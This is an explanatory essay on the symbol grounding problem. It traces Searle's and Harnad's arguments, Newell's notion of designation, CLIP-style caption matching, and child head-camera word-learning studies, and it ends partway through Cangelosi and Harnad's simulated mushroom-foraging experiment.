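Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded people as machines whose brains produce understanding through their biology, as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar. Searle concluded that only something with causal powers equal to those of the brain could have thoughts about the world. He allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and he considered it an empirical question whether other chemistry could have those powers. He later compared this to aeroplanes, which have no feathers but must match a bird's power to overcome gravity.

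Searle thinks that even copying the pattern of the brain's activity would not produce understanding. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT had suggested a program that reproduced every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle gives the man in the room a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction where one nerve cell acts on another. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes share the form of the brain's activity but none of its effects.

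This example is less persuasive than the original room. The man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese is little evidence about the pipes, so Searle has to rely on our sense that plumbing can't think. Paul and Patricia Churchland questioned such intuitions with a story about a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Harnad replied that the magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, at a frequency too low to see, but that we have no reason to expect a similar threshold at which symbol manipulation becomes thought. He may be right, but there could still be a threshold we don't know about.

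Searle extended his argument to neural networks, because an ordinary computer, or the man in the room, could carry out all of a network's calculations. He also imagined a gym where messenger boys play the molecules that carry signals between nerve cells, and "wicked witches" push them away from the desks, as cocaine interferes with the molecules in a real brain. He did not expect anyone to believe that the gym would feel high. If a network had the same physical effects as brain tissue, he would treat the question as one for neurobiology, but he knew of no network designed for that purpose.

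An engineer could not use Searle's argument to decide what to build. A brain has many causal powers, such as using up oxygen, warming the skull and passing electrical signals along its cells, and Searle did not identify the ones that produce meaning. In 1993 he thought so little was known about how the brain works that trying to build an artificial one was "probably a waste of time at present". An engineer also could not try out different designs and keep the one that behaved most like a person. Searle agreed that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like us, but he said we should withdraw the credit on learning that it ran on a formal program.

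Searle granted that only some of the brain's powers are relevant, and Harnad asked in *Harnad responds* how anyone could tell which ones. He proposed to find out by reverse engineering. Researchers would try to build a system that could do everything a brain can do, and would learn from the attempt which of the brain's properties they could leave out. He did not guarantee that the finished system's symbols would mean anything.

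## Harnad's 1990 statement of the problem

Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion that running a program gives symbols no meaning, and wanted to know what else a system would need. In the abstract of his 1990 paper, he asked how the interpretation of a formal symbol system could become "intrinsic to the system", and how meaningless tokens could "be grounded in anything but other meaningless symbols".

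A system's symbols could be connected to things in the world, not just to other symbols, and still have only the meaning that people give them. The drinks machine in Panama, for example, responds to real coins, but its owners decide which coins it is detecting. Harnad wanted a system whose connection with things would also determine what its symbols were about.

### The eight conditions

Harnad aimed his questions at a definite kind of system. He pieced together its definition from Newell, Pylyshyn, Fodor and the founders of the theory of computation, among them Turing and Kurt Gödel. In plain words, a symbol system meets eight conditions:

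1. It has a set of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of tokens, never to their meanings.
5. Applying the rules consists of combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are basic and have no smaller tokens inside them.
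7. Other expressions are composite, which means that they are strings of tokens.
8. A reader can systematically assign meanings to the whole system, including its tokens, its strings, its rules and every manipulation it performs or could perform.

The toy machine with the tokens K, L and M meets these conditions if its rule is stored in memory as a string of tokens. On the family reading, the rule itself means that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If the builder wired the rule into the circuits instead, the machine would print the same strings but would not count as a symbol system.

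Paul Kube suggested to Harnad that the demand for written rules might be too strict, because it would exclude some kinds of Turing machine and might lead to an infinite regress. A machine needs some way of reading a written rule, and if that also had to be a written rule, the machine would need another rule to read that one. In real computers the regress stops at the circuits. Harnad recorded Kube's doubt in a footnote and kept the conditions as they were.

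Harnad wanted explicit rules because an observer can describe almost anything as following a rule. A thermostat that turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70 behaves as if it had an instruction to do so, but it contains none. Ludwig Wittgenstein had distinguished following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with one, and Harnad thought the thermostat did only the latter. John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle objected that minds would then be everywhere. Harnad's definition gives a more practical reason to exclude the thermostat, since an engineer can open it and look for the rule.

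Suppose the owner replaces the thermostat with a programmable controller that stores the string IF TEMP BELOW 70 THEN FURNACE ON. An engineer can change 70 to 60, or FURNACE to FAN, and the controller's behaviour will change to match. TEMP means the same thing in every string that contains it, so a reader who knows the parts can work out the meaning of a new string. The old thermostat's metal strip also responds to temperature, but no piece of it stands for the furnace, so there is no piece to replace with one that stands for the fan.

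Harnad considered this the critical difference, and it depends on the last two conditions, composite strings and an interpretation that fits the whole system. He concluded that an isolated chunk cannot be symbolic, because "being symbolic is a systematic property". If the controller had only that one string, and could neither take it apart nor combine its parts with others, a reader could still read the string as an instruction about the furnace, but it would function only as a switch.

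Harnad applied the same standard to names. If a machine produces "horse" whenever a horse stands in front of it, he saw no justification for interpreting the word as short for "This is a horse". The machine has shown no command of "this", "a" or, most importantly, "is", which connects a subject with what a speaker says about it. It can't report that this is not a horse, or that the horse is behind the barn. Following Fodor and Pylyshyn, Harnad argued that neural networks had this limitation. They could learn names, but their patterns of connections did not have parts that could be separated and recombined according to a syntax.

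Harnad's definition counts only members of a system as symbols, so it already contains the systematic version of the grounding problem, the demand that a whole network of related symbols be grounded and not only separate pairs of words and objects. Such a system has systematicity. Its parts and relations recombine, so if it can handle "A is on B" it can also handle "B is on A". Harnad resisted weakening the conditions because he thought "symbolic" would then lose its link with the theory of computation and become a metaphor that probably varied from speaker to speaker.

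### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

A system can meet all eight conditions without its symbols meaning anything to it, since the last condition requires only that a reader can interpret them. Harnad illustrated this with a dictionary. Suppose you have to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The paper's sample entry, for "zebra", amounts to "striped horse", so you look up the Chinese words for "striped" and "horse" and find more Chinese. If the dictionary has an entry for every word it uses, you can go on like this forever. But the number of entries is finite, so you will eventually come back to one you have already read, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round.

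Harnad thought this task was difficult but possible, because people who decipher ancient languages and secret codes do something like it. They count how often words occur and guess what an ancient culture or an enemy government was likely to write about. These methods depend on what the codebreakers already know. They can guess that a naval message mentions ships because they know what navies do, and they have a first language in which to write the solution.

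In Harnad's other version, you have to learn Chinese as a first language, again with only the dictionary. You have no words to translate into, and no experience of horses to match with the word for "horse". Harnad thought this was impossible, and he compared it to the task of a purely symbolic model of the mind. He did not prove it impossible; his argument relies on the idea that symbols connected only to other symbols can't reveal what any of them is about. An opponent would therefore have to show how a pattern of definitions could single out horses by itself.

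Harnad thought more text would not help. He thought the task would be just as impossible if the learner had all Chinese-language literature and computer programs, and anything else that people can write in symbols. These texts contain far more information about horses than the dictionary does, but all of it is in words the learner doesn't understand.

Harnad's claim about the library concerns knowing what words refer to. A patient learner might discover which words tend to follow which others and then write fluent Chinese, as the man in Searle's room does with his rule book. The fluency of a language model trained only on text therefore doesn't show that Harnad was wrong.

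Harnad also expected a program's lack of grounding to show in its behaviour, but the evidence is now against this. His example was a program that describes a scene and answers questions about it sensibly, but turns out not to know that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. A programmer could add the missing fact, but Harnad expected similar gaps to keep appearing without end, and he compared each addition to a few more turns through the dictionary. Language models trained only on text now answer questions like the one about the telephone easily.

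In another footnote, Harnad described grounding as a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. If symbols alone can do everything an engineer wants, as in an automated dictionary, they do not need intrinsic meaning. But he suspected that grounding might also improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, because people's symbols had intrinsic meaning and people could still do things that computers could not.

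### Why he would not just add a camera

Fodor and other supporters of the symbolic theory usually answered the dictionary problem by saying that symbols get their meaning from connecting the system to the world "in the right way". Many of them thought of the mind as a self-contained module for manipulating symbols, which would need only peripheral devices in order to see. Harnad objected that finding the right way to make that connection was almost the whole problem of explaining cognition.

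Suppose a company has built a symbolic planner for a household robot, with strings such as CUP ON TABLE and rules for tidying up. It then adds a camera, which outputs a grid of brightness values. The company still needs a process that turns the grid into CUP when the camera faces a teacup, a mug lying on its side or a cup half hidden by a teapot, but not when it faces a sugar bowl. The planner can't do this, because its rules cover only what to do once it has the symbol CUP.

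Harnad therefore proposed to build a symbol system up from the senses. Each basic symbol would name a kind of thing and be attached to a detector for that kind, and longer strings would combine these names. He saw "only one viable route from sense to symbols: from the ground up", whereas many researchers hoped that work on symbols and work on the senses would meet in the middle.

The detectors would also affect how the system used its symbols. In an ordinary computer, a programmer can replace CUP with X7 everywhere without changing what the program does. In Harnad's system, what happens to CUP would depend partly on what cups look like. His own definition of a symbol system lets the rules respond only to the arbitrary shapes of the tokens, so strictly speaking, the grounded system he wanted would not be one. He could have fixed this by letting the rules also respond to the shapes of sensory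 input, since those shapes aren't meanings either. He did not revise the definition, and said he knew of no formal analysis of such systems.

Harnad's case against adding sensors to a finished system is also weaker than his case against leaving them out. An engineer could train a cup detector separately and attach it to the planner, and the robot's symbol CUP would then pick out cups. This robot would count as grounded if it passed Harnad's tests, which do not depend on how a system was built. His objection makes more sense as a prediction that such additions will not be enough to match human abilities. By 1991 he was writing only that symbolic function "may have to be" grounded from the bottom up.

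### The two tests

Harnad proposed a formal test and a behavioural test. A system passes the formal test if it meets the eight conditions. It passes the behavioural test if it can "discriminate, identify and describe all the objects and states of affairs" its symbols refer to. To discriminate is to judge whether two things differ and by how much. To identify something is to give it the right name.

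A program for arithmetic can pass the formal test even if it can't pick out two objects in the world. A camera system that labels horses does some of what the behavioural test requires, but it fails the formal test. Even the behavioural test requires more than labels, because a system with words for states of affairs must also distinguish between them, such as a cup being on a book and a book being on a cup.

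Together, the tests help decide between the toy machine's two readings, the family and the company. If the machine could also find Ada, Ben and Cleo, and could tell parents from managers when it met them, the company reading would no longer fit. Harnad held that a system's behaviour fixes the interpretation of its symbols in this way. He added in his 2003 encyclopedia entry that a system's dealings with the world must fit what its symbols appear to mean. If a robot named every cup correctly but always tried to pour tea into plates, an observer would have reason to doubt that its word "cup" meant cup.

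A robot with names for three blocks and a word for "on" might pass both tests, because it might be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything it had symbols for. Harnad wanted abilities on a human scale. His standard for this was the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must match people in dealing with real objects as well as in conversation. Turing had hidden the machine so that its looks would not bias the judge, but Harnad thought looks mattered less to people who had grown fond of the robots in *Star Wars*.

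Harnad wanted a model to reproduce the whole range of abilities because each additional ability rules out more wrong theories. Countless wrong theories could explain how a machine does a few things in a small artificial world, just as countless wrong laws of motion could fit some movements of some objects. He also argued that language probably depends on bodily skills, because many species have such skills without language and he knew of none that had language without them. This is better evidence about evolution than about machines, and language models now converse fluently without bodies.

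Researchers could make the test stricter still by requiring the candidate to match a person down to the neurons and molecules. Harnad guessed that this would be unnecessary, though he thought data about the brain might help people build a robot that passes the Total Turing Test.

Harnad conceded in 1990 that passing his tests would be "no guarantee that our model has captured subjective meaning", but he thought it was as close as anyone could get. He later compared this with physics, where no one can prove that the world really follows a theory's laws rather than merely behaving as if it did, but this doubt makes no difference to anyone. The same doubt about a robot is more troubling, because we know from our own experience what the robot would lack if it only behaved as if it understood.

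Searle rejected behavioural tests altogether. He pointed out that an electric engine and a petrol engine can have the same power output, yet nobody infers that they have the same internal states. He also objected to the word "grounding", which he considered unnecessary if it meant mental content and irrelevant if it meant something else.

In his response to Searle, Harnad wrote that only conscious minds have intrinsic meaning. He wondered whether a grounded system's meaning might just be a stronger form of the kind that outsiders give it, and doubted that evidence or logic could settle this. He had been more confident in 1990, when he wrote that the meanings in a system that passed both tests would be intrinsic to it. But Searle's objection to the word still fails. Being able to find a cup on hearing "cup" is less than conscious thought, but it is an important part of using the word, and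 a system with only a dictionary can't do it.

### Symbols that designate and symbols that a reader can interpret

Harnad listed Newell among the sources of his definition of a symbol system but left out designation, the relation that mattered most to Newell. Harnad's eighth condition requires only that the system can be interpreted.

The definitions therefore classify some cases differently. The toy machine's K is a symbol for Harnad, because a reader can take it as Ada's name throughout, but it doesn't designate Ada in Newell's sense, because nothing the machine does depends on her. Conversely, a smoke alarm's internal signal designates smoke by Newell and Simon's definition, because it makes the alarm's behaviour depend on smoke, but Harnad would not call it a symbol, because it doesn't combine with any others.

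Part of the disagreement between Newell and Harnad is over the word "symbol". Newell would hardly call a token a symbol if it gave access to nothing, while Harnad uses the word for such tokens and thinks computers normally contain them. Harnad could therefore call symbol systems ungrounded without denying that Newell's robot can lift a block. He would still ask how the robot came to have a symbol that picks out blocks.

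The definitions also differ over whether separate links between symbols and things are enough. Newell's relation can hold between one expression and one object, so an engineer could set up the links one at a time. Harnad requires an interpretation that fits the whole system, so a robot with a separate link for every name would still have to combine the names into statements. He did not always use "grounded" this strictly, since he also applied it to a network that had learned only names.

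| | Newell | Searle | Harnad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does he ask? | What are symbols, and how do they make intelligent action possible? | Can running a program be enough for understanding? | How can a system's symbols mean something to the system itself? |
| What links a symbol to a thing? | A process that, given the symbol, acts on the thing or behaves in ways that depend on it | A mind, which only a brain or something with equal causal powers can produce | The system's own ability to pick out the thing through its senses |
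| What would count as success? | Intelligent action with the same scope as human action | A machine that duplicates the brain's relevant causal powers, however it behaves | Passing the formal and behavioural tests, and the Total Turing Test at human scale, with no guarantee of subjective meaning |
| Would single links be enough? | Yes, for one symbol to designate one thing, but general intelligence also needs complex expressions | No, because a camera only gives the program more symbols to manipulate | No, because the names must also combine into statements that a reader can interpret systematically |

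## How a name is tied to a kind of thing

Harnad used the word "horse" to explain how the detector behind a basic name might work. The process has four stages and begins with light from the horse.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory projection | Light from the horse | A pattern on the retina or on a camera's sensor |
| Iconic representation | That pattern | An internal copy that keeps the pattern's shape |
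| Categorical representation | The copy | Only the features that separate horses from things that look like them |
| Name | Those features | The word "horse" |

The internal copy, or icon, lets a system tell things apart. To compare two horses, the system lays one icon over the other and measures how much they differ. It can do this without naming the animals or knowing what they are. It also needs little memory, because both animals are in view at once or appear in quick succession.

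A system can't identify a horse from icons alone. It might store an icon of every horse it has seen and call a new animal a horse if the animal closely matches one of them. But a single horse casts a different shape on the retina from every angle, and these shapes blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys. A horse seen from the front may look more like a mule seen from the front than like the same horse seen from the side. Harnad allowed that icons might be enough in a world where members of different categories could never be confused.

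The categorical representation keeps only the features of the icon that reliably separate horses from whatever the system might mistake for them, so the right features depend on the alternatives. Having four legs separates horses from stones but not from mules, for which ear length might work better. Features that have always worked can also fail later. Harnad used Kripke's example of people who name gold by its shiny yellow look and then discover fool's gold. Evolution may have supplied a few detectors, but Harnad thought people learn most of them, probably including the one for horses.

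Some philosophers and psychologists doubted that the members of a category share features that identify them. Wittgenstein had argued that games have no single feature in common, and his readers extended the point to horses and most other categories. Harnad replied that people could not sort things as reliably as they do if the input contained no features to distinguish them, and that nobody had yet searched for those features with a powerful enough learning method. Image-recognition networks have since learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories, often using combinations of features that nobody can put into words.

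### Learning which name to give

Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the features. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993), he added that the network was only a placeholder for any mechanism that could learn them.

What the network learns is a function from inputs to names. Let x be the icon, written as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each point in an image. The detector c turns x into a shorter list, c(x), and a last step g picks a name from that list:

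name = g(c(x))

Training on labelled examples adjusts both c and g. Every horse gets the same name, so c doesn't have to preserve the differences between horses.

Suppose that four animals differ only in the length of their ears, which their icons record as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The trainer calls the first two horses and the last two mules. After training, the detector might turn the four values into 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The two horses are now 0.1 apart instead of 0.2, and so are the two mules, but the gap between the second horse and the first mule has grown from 0.2 to 0.6.

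Psychologists call this effect categorical perception. Distances shrink within a category and grow between categories. For example, people find it easier to tell apart two shades on either side of a colour boundary than two equally different shades on the same side. *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* describes networks that learned to name shapes and also modelled the effect.

Categorical perception makes naming easier, because any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 will now separate the horses from the mules. But it is not evidence that the categories are right. If the trainer had mixed up the labels, the same learning process would have moved the animals apart according to those labels.

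### Matching pictures with captions

Labelling pictures by hand is slow, so developers used the text that already accompanies pictures on the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their texts and trained a model called CLIP to work out which text belonged to which image. They had first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption. Matching whole captions to images was about four times as efficient as even a simple version of word prediction that ignored word order.

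CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, v, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, u. Their similarity, v·u, is found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. It lies between −1 and 1 once both lists have been scaled to a standard size. CLIP was trained on batches of N images with their N captions, where N was 32,768. Of the N × N possible pairings of an image with a caption, only N are correct.

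The loss is a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, write the loss for images in this form:

Loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ / τ) ]

- vᵢ·uᵢ is the similarity between image i and its own caption.
- vᵢ·uⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j. The sum over j includes every caption in the batch, both the right one and the wrong ones.
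- τ, called the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. Vong and Lake set it to 0.07.
- exp makes every term positive, so the fraction is the right caption's share of the total. It works as the probability that the model gives to the right caption.
- −log turns that probability into a penalty, which is zero for a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.
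- Σᵢ and 1/N average the penalty over all the images.

A second loss measures the reverse, how well the model picks the right image for each caption, and the total loss is the average of the two.

For example, a batch might contain two images, a horse and a boat. If the horse picture has a similarity of 0.5 to "a horse in a field" and 0.3 to "a boat at sea", the right caption gets a probability of 0.95 and the penalty is 0.06. If the similarities are reversed, the probability is 0.05 and the penalty is 2.91. With a temperature of 1, the first probability would be only 0.55, and getting the match right would reduce the penalty only slightly.

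Training therefore draws each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) calls the closeness of matching pairs "alignment" and the even spread of everything else "uniformity". Images with similar captions should also end up close together, much as distances shrink in categorical perception.

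To name a new picture, a user gives CLIP a list of possible names, and CLIP picks the one most similar to the picture. This is Harnad's last stage, with v as c(x) and the comparison as g. Naming a horse doesn't require handling word order or relations, which models like CLIP often get wrong.

### One child's head camera

Children learn their first words without 400 million captions. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a similar method could learn from a child's own experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The video contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They treated a frame and an utterance as a matching pair if they occurred at the same time.

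In the test, the model was given a word and four frames from the child's world and had to choose the frame the word described. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 concepts, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the model had learned from words and sights occurring together. CLIP scored only a little higher on the same frames, at 66.7%.

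The model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. It scored 34.7% on photographs of single objects against a white background, covering 64 concepts, while CLIP scored 99.4%. Much of what it had learned was tied to how things looked in one child's surroundings. Harnad's detector is supposed to pick out any horse, so this second test is closer to the ability he described.

The training material was also easier than a child's in that the words were written and already separated, but harder in that the model saw only still frames and could not pick anything up or look behind it. The researchers estimated that one directly labelled picture was worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

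### Larger recordings and a look inside

Vong and Lake repeated the study with about 500 hours of video from three children, training a separate model for each child. On 41 categories, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score came from a child whose parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show.

The largest study so far, by Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), uses 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* describes how they trained models to match the video with what people were saying, then tested the models on photographs of 60 common objects. The best model scored 81.6%, but its vision network had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose vision networks had learned only from the children's video did far worse. Those networks could still sort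 the clean test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the difficulty was connecting words with objects in cluttered scenes.

Frank and colleagues also found that only about 10% of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame, or perhaps 16% after correction against human judgments. Training on that fraction alone raised the best score to 88.8%. Toddlers are very sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, which helps them find such moments. At one year old, children recognise few of the test words, despite having had more hours of experience than the models, but in their second year they improve much faster than the models do with more data.

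Other researchers have tried to make the learning conditions more realistic. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, point out that a learner has to work out both when the named thing appears and where it is in the frame. Their model finds candidate objects, follows them for a short time, and only then matches them with the utterance. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can learn names from a single pass through the video in its original order, whereas earlier models went through shuffled data many times. But this model stored a large amount of earlier material and kept returning to it.

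In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for where a network links a word to a scene. They trained small language models on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about the scene, such as "child takes book". They gave the "book" in the notes and the "book" in speech two unrelated code numbers, so the models had to learn that the two went together. Then they measured surprisal, which is low when a model gives the next word a high probability. Surprisal for the spoken word was lower after a note that mentioned a book than after one that mentioned a toy. How often the two codes had occurred together explained much of this difference early in training, but less later.

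The link depended mainly on a few attention heads in the middle layers of the network. Attention heads carry information from one part of the input to another. Switching off those few heads raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads made almost no difference. Transformers, the design behind most language models, learned the link, as did the newer Mamba-2 design, but the older LSTM design did not.

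By Harnad's standard, the experiment with transcripts is not about grounding, because the notes are words too. He had already criticised networks in 1993 that merely connect one set of symbols with another. Wu and colleagues accept that this part of their work can be seen as a study of how symbols are tied to each other. They also repeated the experiment with photographs, using a vision network trained only on images. Switching off the most specialised heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off other heads raised it to 7.87. The effect is smaller than with transcripts, but it is better evidence for grounding because these heads carry information from the part of the photograph showing the object to the word for it.

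### Whether the trainer supplies the meaning

In all these systems, people chose the training material and decided what counted as a right answer. The cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater objected in 1992 that any content we ascribe to a network is "parasitic on our interpretation of that network". In *Symbol Grounding* (1993), they explained that the inputs to most networks were codes prepared by a programmer. Like the tokens of the toy machine, these codes could be interpreted in more than one way.

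Harnad agreed with them about such networks, but his own proposal started from light reflected by real objects. Reinterpreting the signals from a robot's camera cannot make the camera respond to boats instead of horses. A robot that picks out cats when it uses the symbol CAT will keep doing so whether or not anyone reads CAT as "cat".

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a stricter standard in 2005. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, they proposed the zero semantical commitment condition, which has three parts:

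1. The system must not start with any meanings or other semantic resources already installed.
2. Nobody who already has such resources may load them into the system from outside.
3. The system may have other capacities of its own, such as computational, perceptual and educational ones, as long as these are not semantic.

Taddeo and Floridi tested Harnad's proposal on an imaginary robot called PERC, which has a video camera and starts without any meanings. Suppose PERC arrives at the category "quadruped animal". If it learned from labelled examples, people chose the examples and corrected its mistakes. If it looked for patterns without labels, people still had to build in a preference for some patterns over others and check whether the resulting groups made sense. They also asked how PERC could know that a picture of a white horse represents horses because of its four legs and not its colour.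 They concluded that Harnad's proposal and seven others all broke the condition.

Their point about checking is weak, because PERC would sort animals the same way if no supervisor looked at its groups and approved them. Their point about labels is stronger, because the people who write labels and captions already know what the words mean.

Harnad's reply to Christiansen and Chater gives an example where no person does the labelling. He imagines people who live on mushrooms, where the edible kind looks very much like a mildly poisonous kind. Foragers fall ill if they eat the poisonous kind and go hungry if they refuse the edible one. These consequences train the forager's detector, and a poisonous mushroom causes illness however anyone interprets it. Taddeo and Floridi could still object that the forager's body has a built-in aversion to illness. That aversion would break their condition only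 if it counts as a semantic resource.

In 2007 they proposed their own solution. One part of their robot acts on its surroundings, and another part attaches symbols to the internal states that go with those actions. A symbol might first stand for the robot's own state as it turns away from a wall. The robot needs no labels from a human teacher, but an engineer still has to decide which of its states count as the same, much as PERC's designer has to decide which patterns PERC will prefer. A symbol for the robot's own state is also still far from a name for horses.

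Children probably don't meet the condition either. As Frank and colleagues note, it helps a learner to know that words name whole objects and that things of the same kind usually have the same shape, and some of a child's visual abilities may be inherited. Children also learn their words from adults who already know what the words mean. Taddeo and Floridi might count learning from parents among the "educational" capacities they allow, but the same exception could then cover a network that learns from labels. The condition therefore either excludes children, whose words are supposed to be a clear case of intrinsic meaning, or allows enough teaching that being trained by someone is not sufficient to exclude a network.

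Harnad's own requirement is more reasonable, because it rules out only connections that depend solely on outside interpreters. A trained network can meet it for "horse" if it keeps recognising horses without help. Unlike the forager's mistakes, CLIP's mistakes after training have no consequences for CLIP itself.

### The rabbit

Even a reliable detector doesn't settle exactly what the name tied to it stands for. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might also mean an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) treats the related question of which of several objects in view a speaker means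 as the classic puzzle of how children learn words.

More examples can rule out some mistakes. If "gavagai" meant grass, people would also say it when there was no rabbit. The head-camera model made this kind of mistake when it also connected "hand" with sand, because the people around the child mentioned hands mostly when the child was playing with sand. Recordings that mentioned hands at mealtimes would probably have helped. Christiansen and Chater point out that some doubt always remains, because any finite set of examples of people also fits an odd category such as "person or pattern of shadows". The learner's response to new cases shows which category it has acquired, but if it calls a shadow a person, an observer has to decide whether it made a mistake or had learned the odd category.

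No number of examples can separate "rabbit" from "attached rabbit part", because one is present whenever the other is. Detectors for the two would give the same output for every picture. Harnad could reply that he set out to explain which things people call by which names, not what those things really are. The two meanings can be distinguished only when "gavagai" combines with other words. A speaker who says there is one gavagai in a field containing one whole rabbit is probably not counting parts. Quine thought that even this would not settle which meaning is right, since a translator could reinterpret "one" to make the other meaning fit. A system that has only names can't draw the distinction, because it has no way to say "one gavagai" or "the same gavagai".

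## How new words get their meaning from words already grounded

People can learn what "zebra" means without seeing a zebra. Harnad imagined a learner who can already pick out horses and stripes, and who then hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes. He wrote the new word as a combination of the old ones:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

In Harnad's proposal, the learner starts with only a verbal description of a zebra as a horse with stripes. Because "horse" and "stripes" are each already connected to a detector, the learner can identify a zebra on first sight by checking whether both detectors respond. "Zebra" is thus connected to its referent through words that are already grounded. Researchers call this process grounding transfer.

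Harnad (1997), in *Re: Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, a message to a correspondent, wrote that a learner can recognise a zebra this way only if some person or book supplies the description and the learner already knows what its words mean. As with the Chinese dictionary, some words must eventually connect directly with things, though Harnad did not insist that "horse" be one of them. He said the learner would also need a few logical words, such as "not", "and" and "all".

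The new word's meaning is limited to what the description contains, so the learner doesn't know how big zebras are and might call a horse in a striped blanket a zebra. But a description can also teach a word for something the learner could never experience. Angelo Cangelosi, who ran many of the experiments on grounding transfer, gives the example of a unicorn in *Symbol Grounding in Connectionist and Adaptive Agent Models* (2005). Someone who has seen horses and horns can learn the word from "an animal similar to a horse with a horn". This learner could then recognise a unicorn in a painting, even though there are no real unicorns to train a detector on.

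### Circles, squares and striped horses

Cangelosi, Alberto Greco and Harnad tested the idea on small neural networks in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*. Their pictures showed circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles on a grid of 50 by 50 pixels. Each network had a "retina" of 49 input units, each responding to a round patch of the picture 11 pixels wide. Six more input units stood for the names "circle", "ellipse", "square", "rectangle", "symmetric" and "asymmetric". All the inputs fed into five hidden units, which fed a set of outputs with the same layout as the inputs.

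The training set had 64 pictures of each shape, in eight sizes and eight positions. Ten networks, with different random connections at the start, went through three stages:

1. **Sorting.** In 10,000 passes through the pictures, the network learned to respond to each one by producing the largest example of the same shape.
2. **Naming.** In 2,000 passes, it learned to give the shape's name as well.
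3. **Description.** In 1,000 passes, it received names without pictures. "Circle" and "square" each came with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" each came with "asymmetric". The network had to reproduce both names.

In the test, the networks received only the pictures. The first two stages had included these pictures, but never with the words "symmetric" or "asymmetric". The networks still produced the correct word of the two 92% of the time. Eight of the ten networks passed, which required naming at least half the pictures of every shape correctly.

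For comparison, the researchers trained networks that skipped the naming stage, so "circle" had no connection with circles when it appeared next to "symmetric". These networks scored 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two words, but three of the ten passed. The sorting stage had probably helped them, because it had already partly separated the new categories, leaving circles and squares closer to each other in the hidden units (0.82 apart) than either was to ellipses (1.12 for circles and 1.42 for squares).

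"Symmetric" also overstates what the networks learned, because ellipses and rectangles have lines of symmetry too. The descriptions listed the shapes the word covered but gave no feature those shapes share, so there is no reason to expect one of these networks to apply the word to a regular hexagon.

The second experiment was closer to Harnad's example. The networks learned names for the shapes of a horse and a turtle, and for stripes and spots. Then they received "horse" and "stripes" together with "zebra", and "turtle" and "spots" together with "sportoise", a word the researchers made up. They were tested on pictures of striped horses and spotted turtles, which they had never seen. Eight of the ten networks named both animals correctly at least half the time, but none of another ten that had skipped the naming stage did. Six of those ten called most striped horses "zebra" but never got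 a sportoise right, which suggests that they tended to give the same word whatever the picture showed.

### Learning by hearsay against learning by trial

If descriptions can replace experience, they should save a great deal of effort. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad (2001) proposed that this saving made language useful to our ancestors. They called learning by trial and error "toil" and learning from other people's descriptions "theft", though they considered the theft usually victimless because the person who shares the knowledge keeps it.

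They tested the proposal with simulated foragers on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 40 mushrooms. A forager should eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of those with a dark stalk. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should eat it, mark its location and come back later, because more of the same kind will grow there. The mushrooms also have three other features that don't matter. A small neural network controls each forager, which calls out EAT, MARK or RETURN as it acts.

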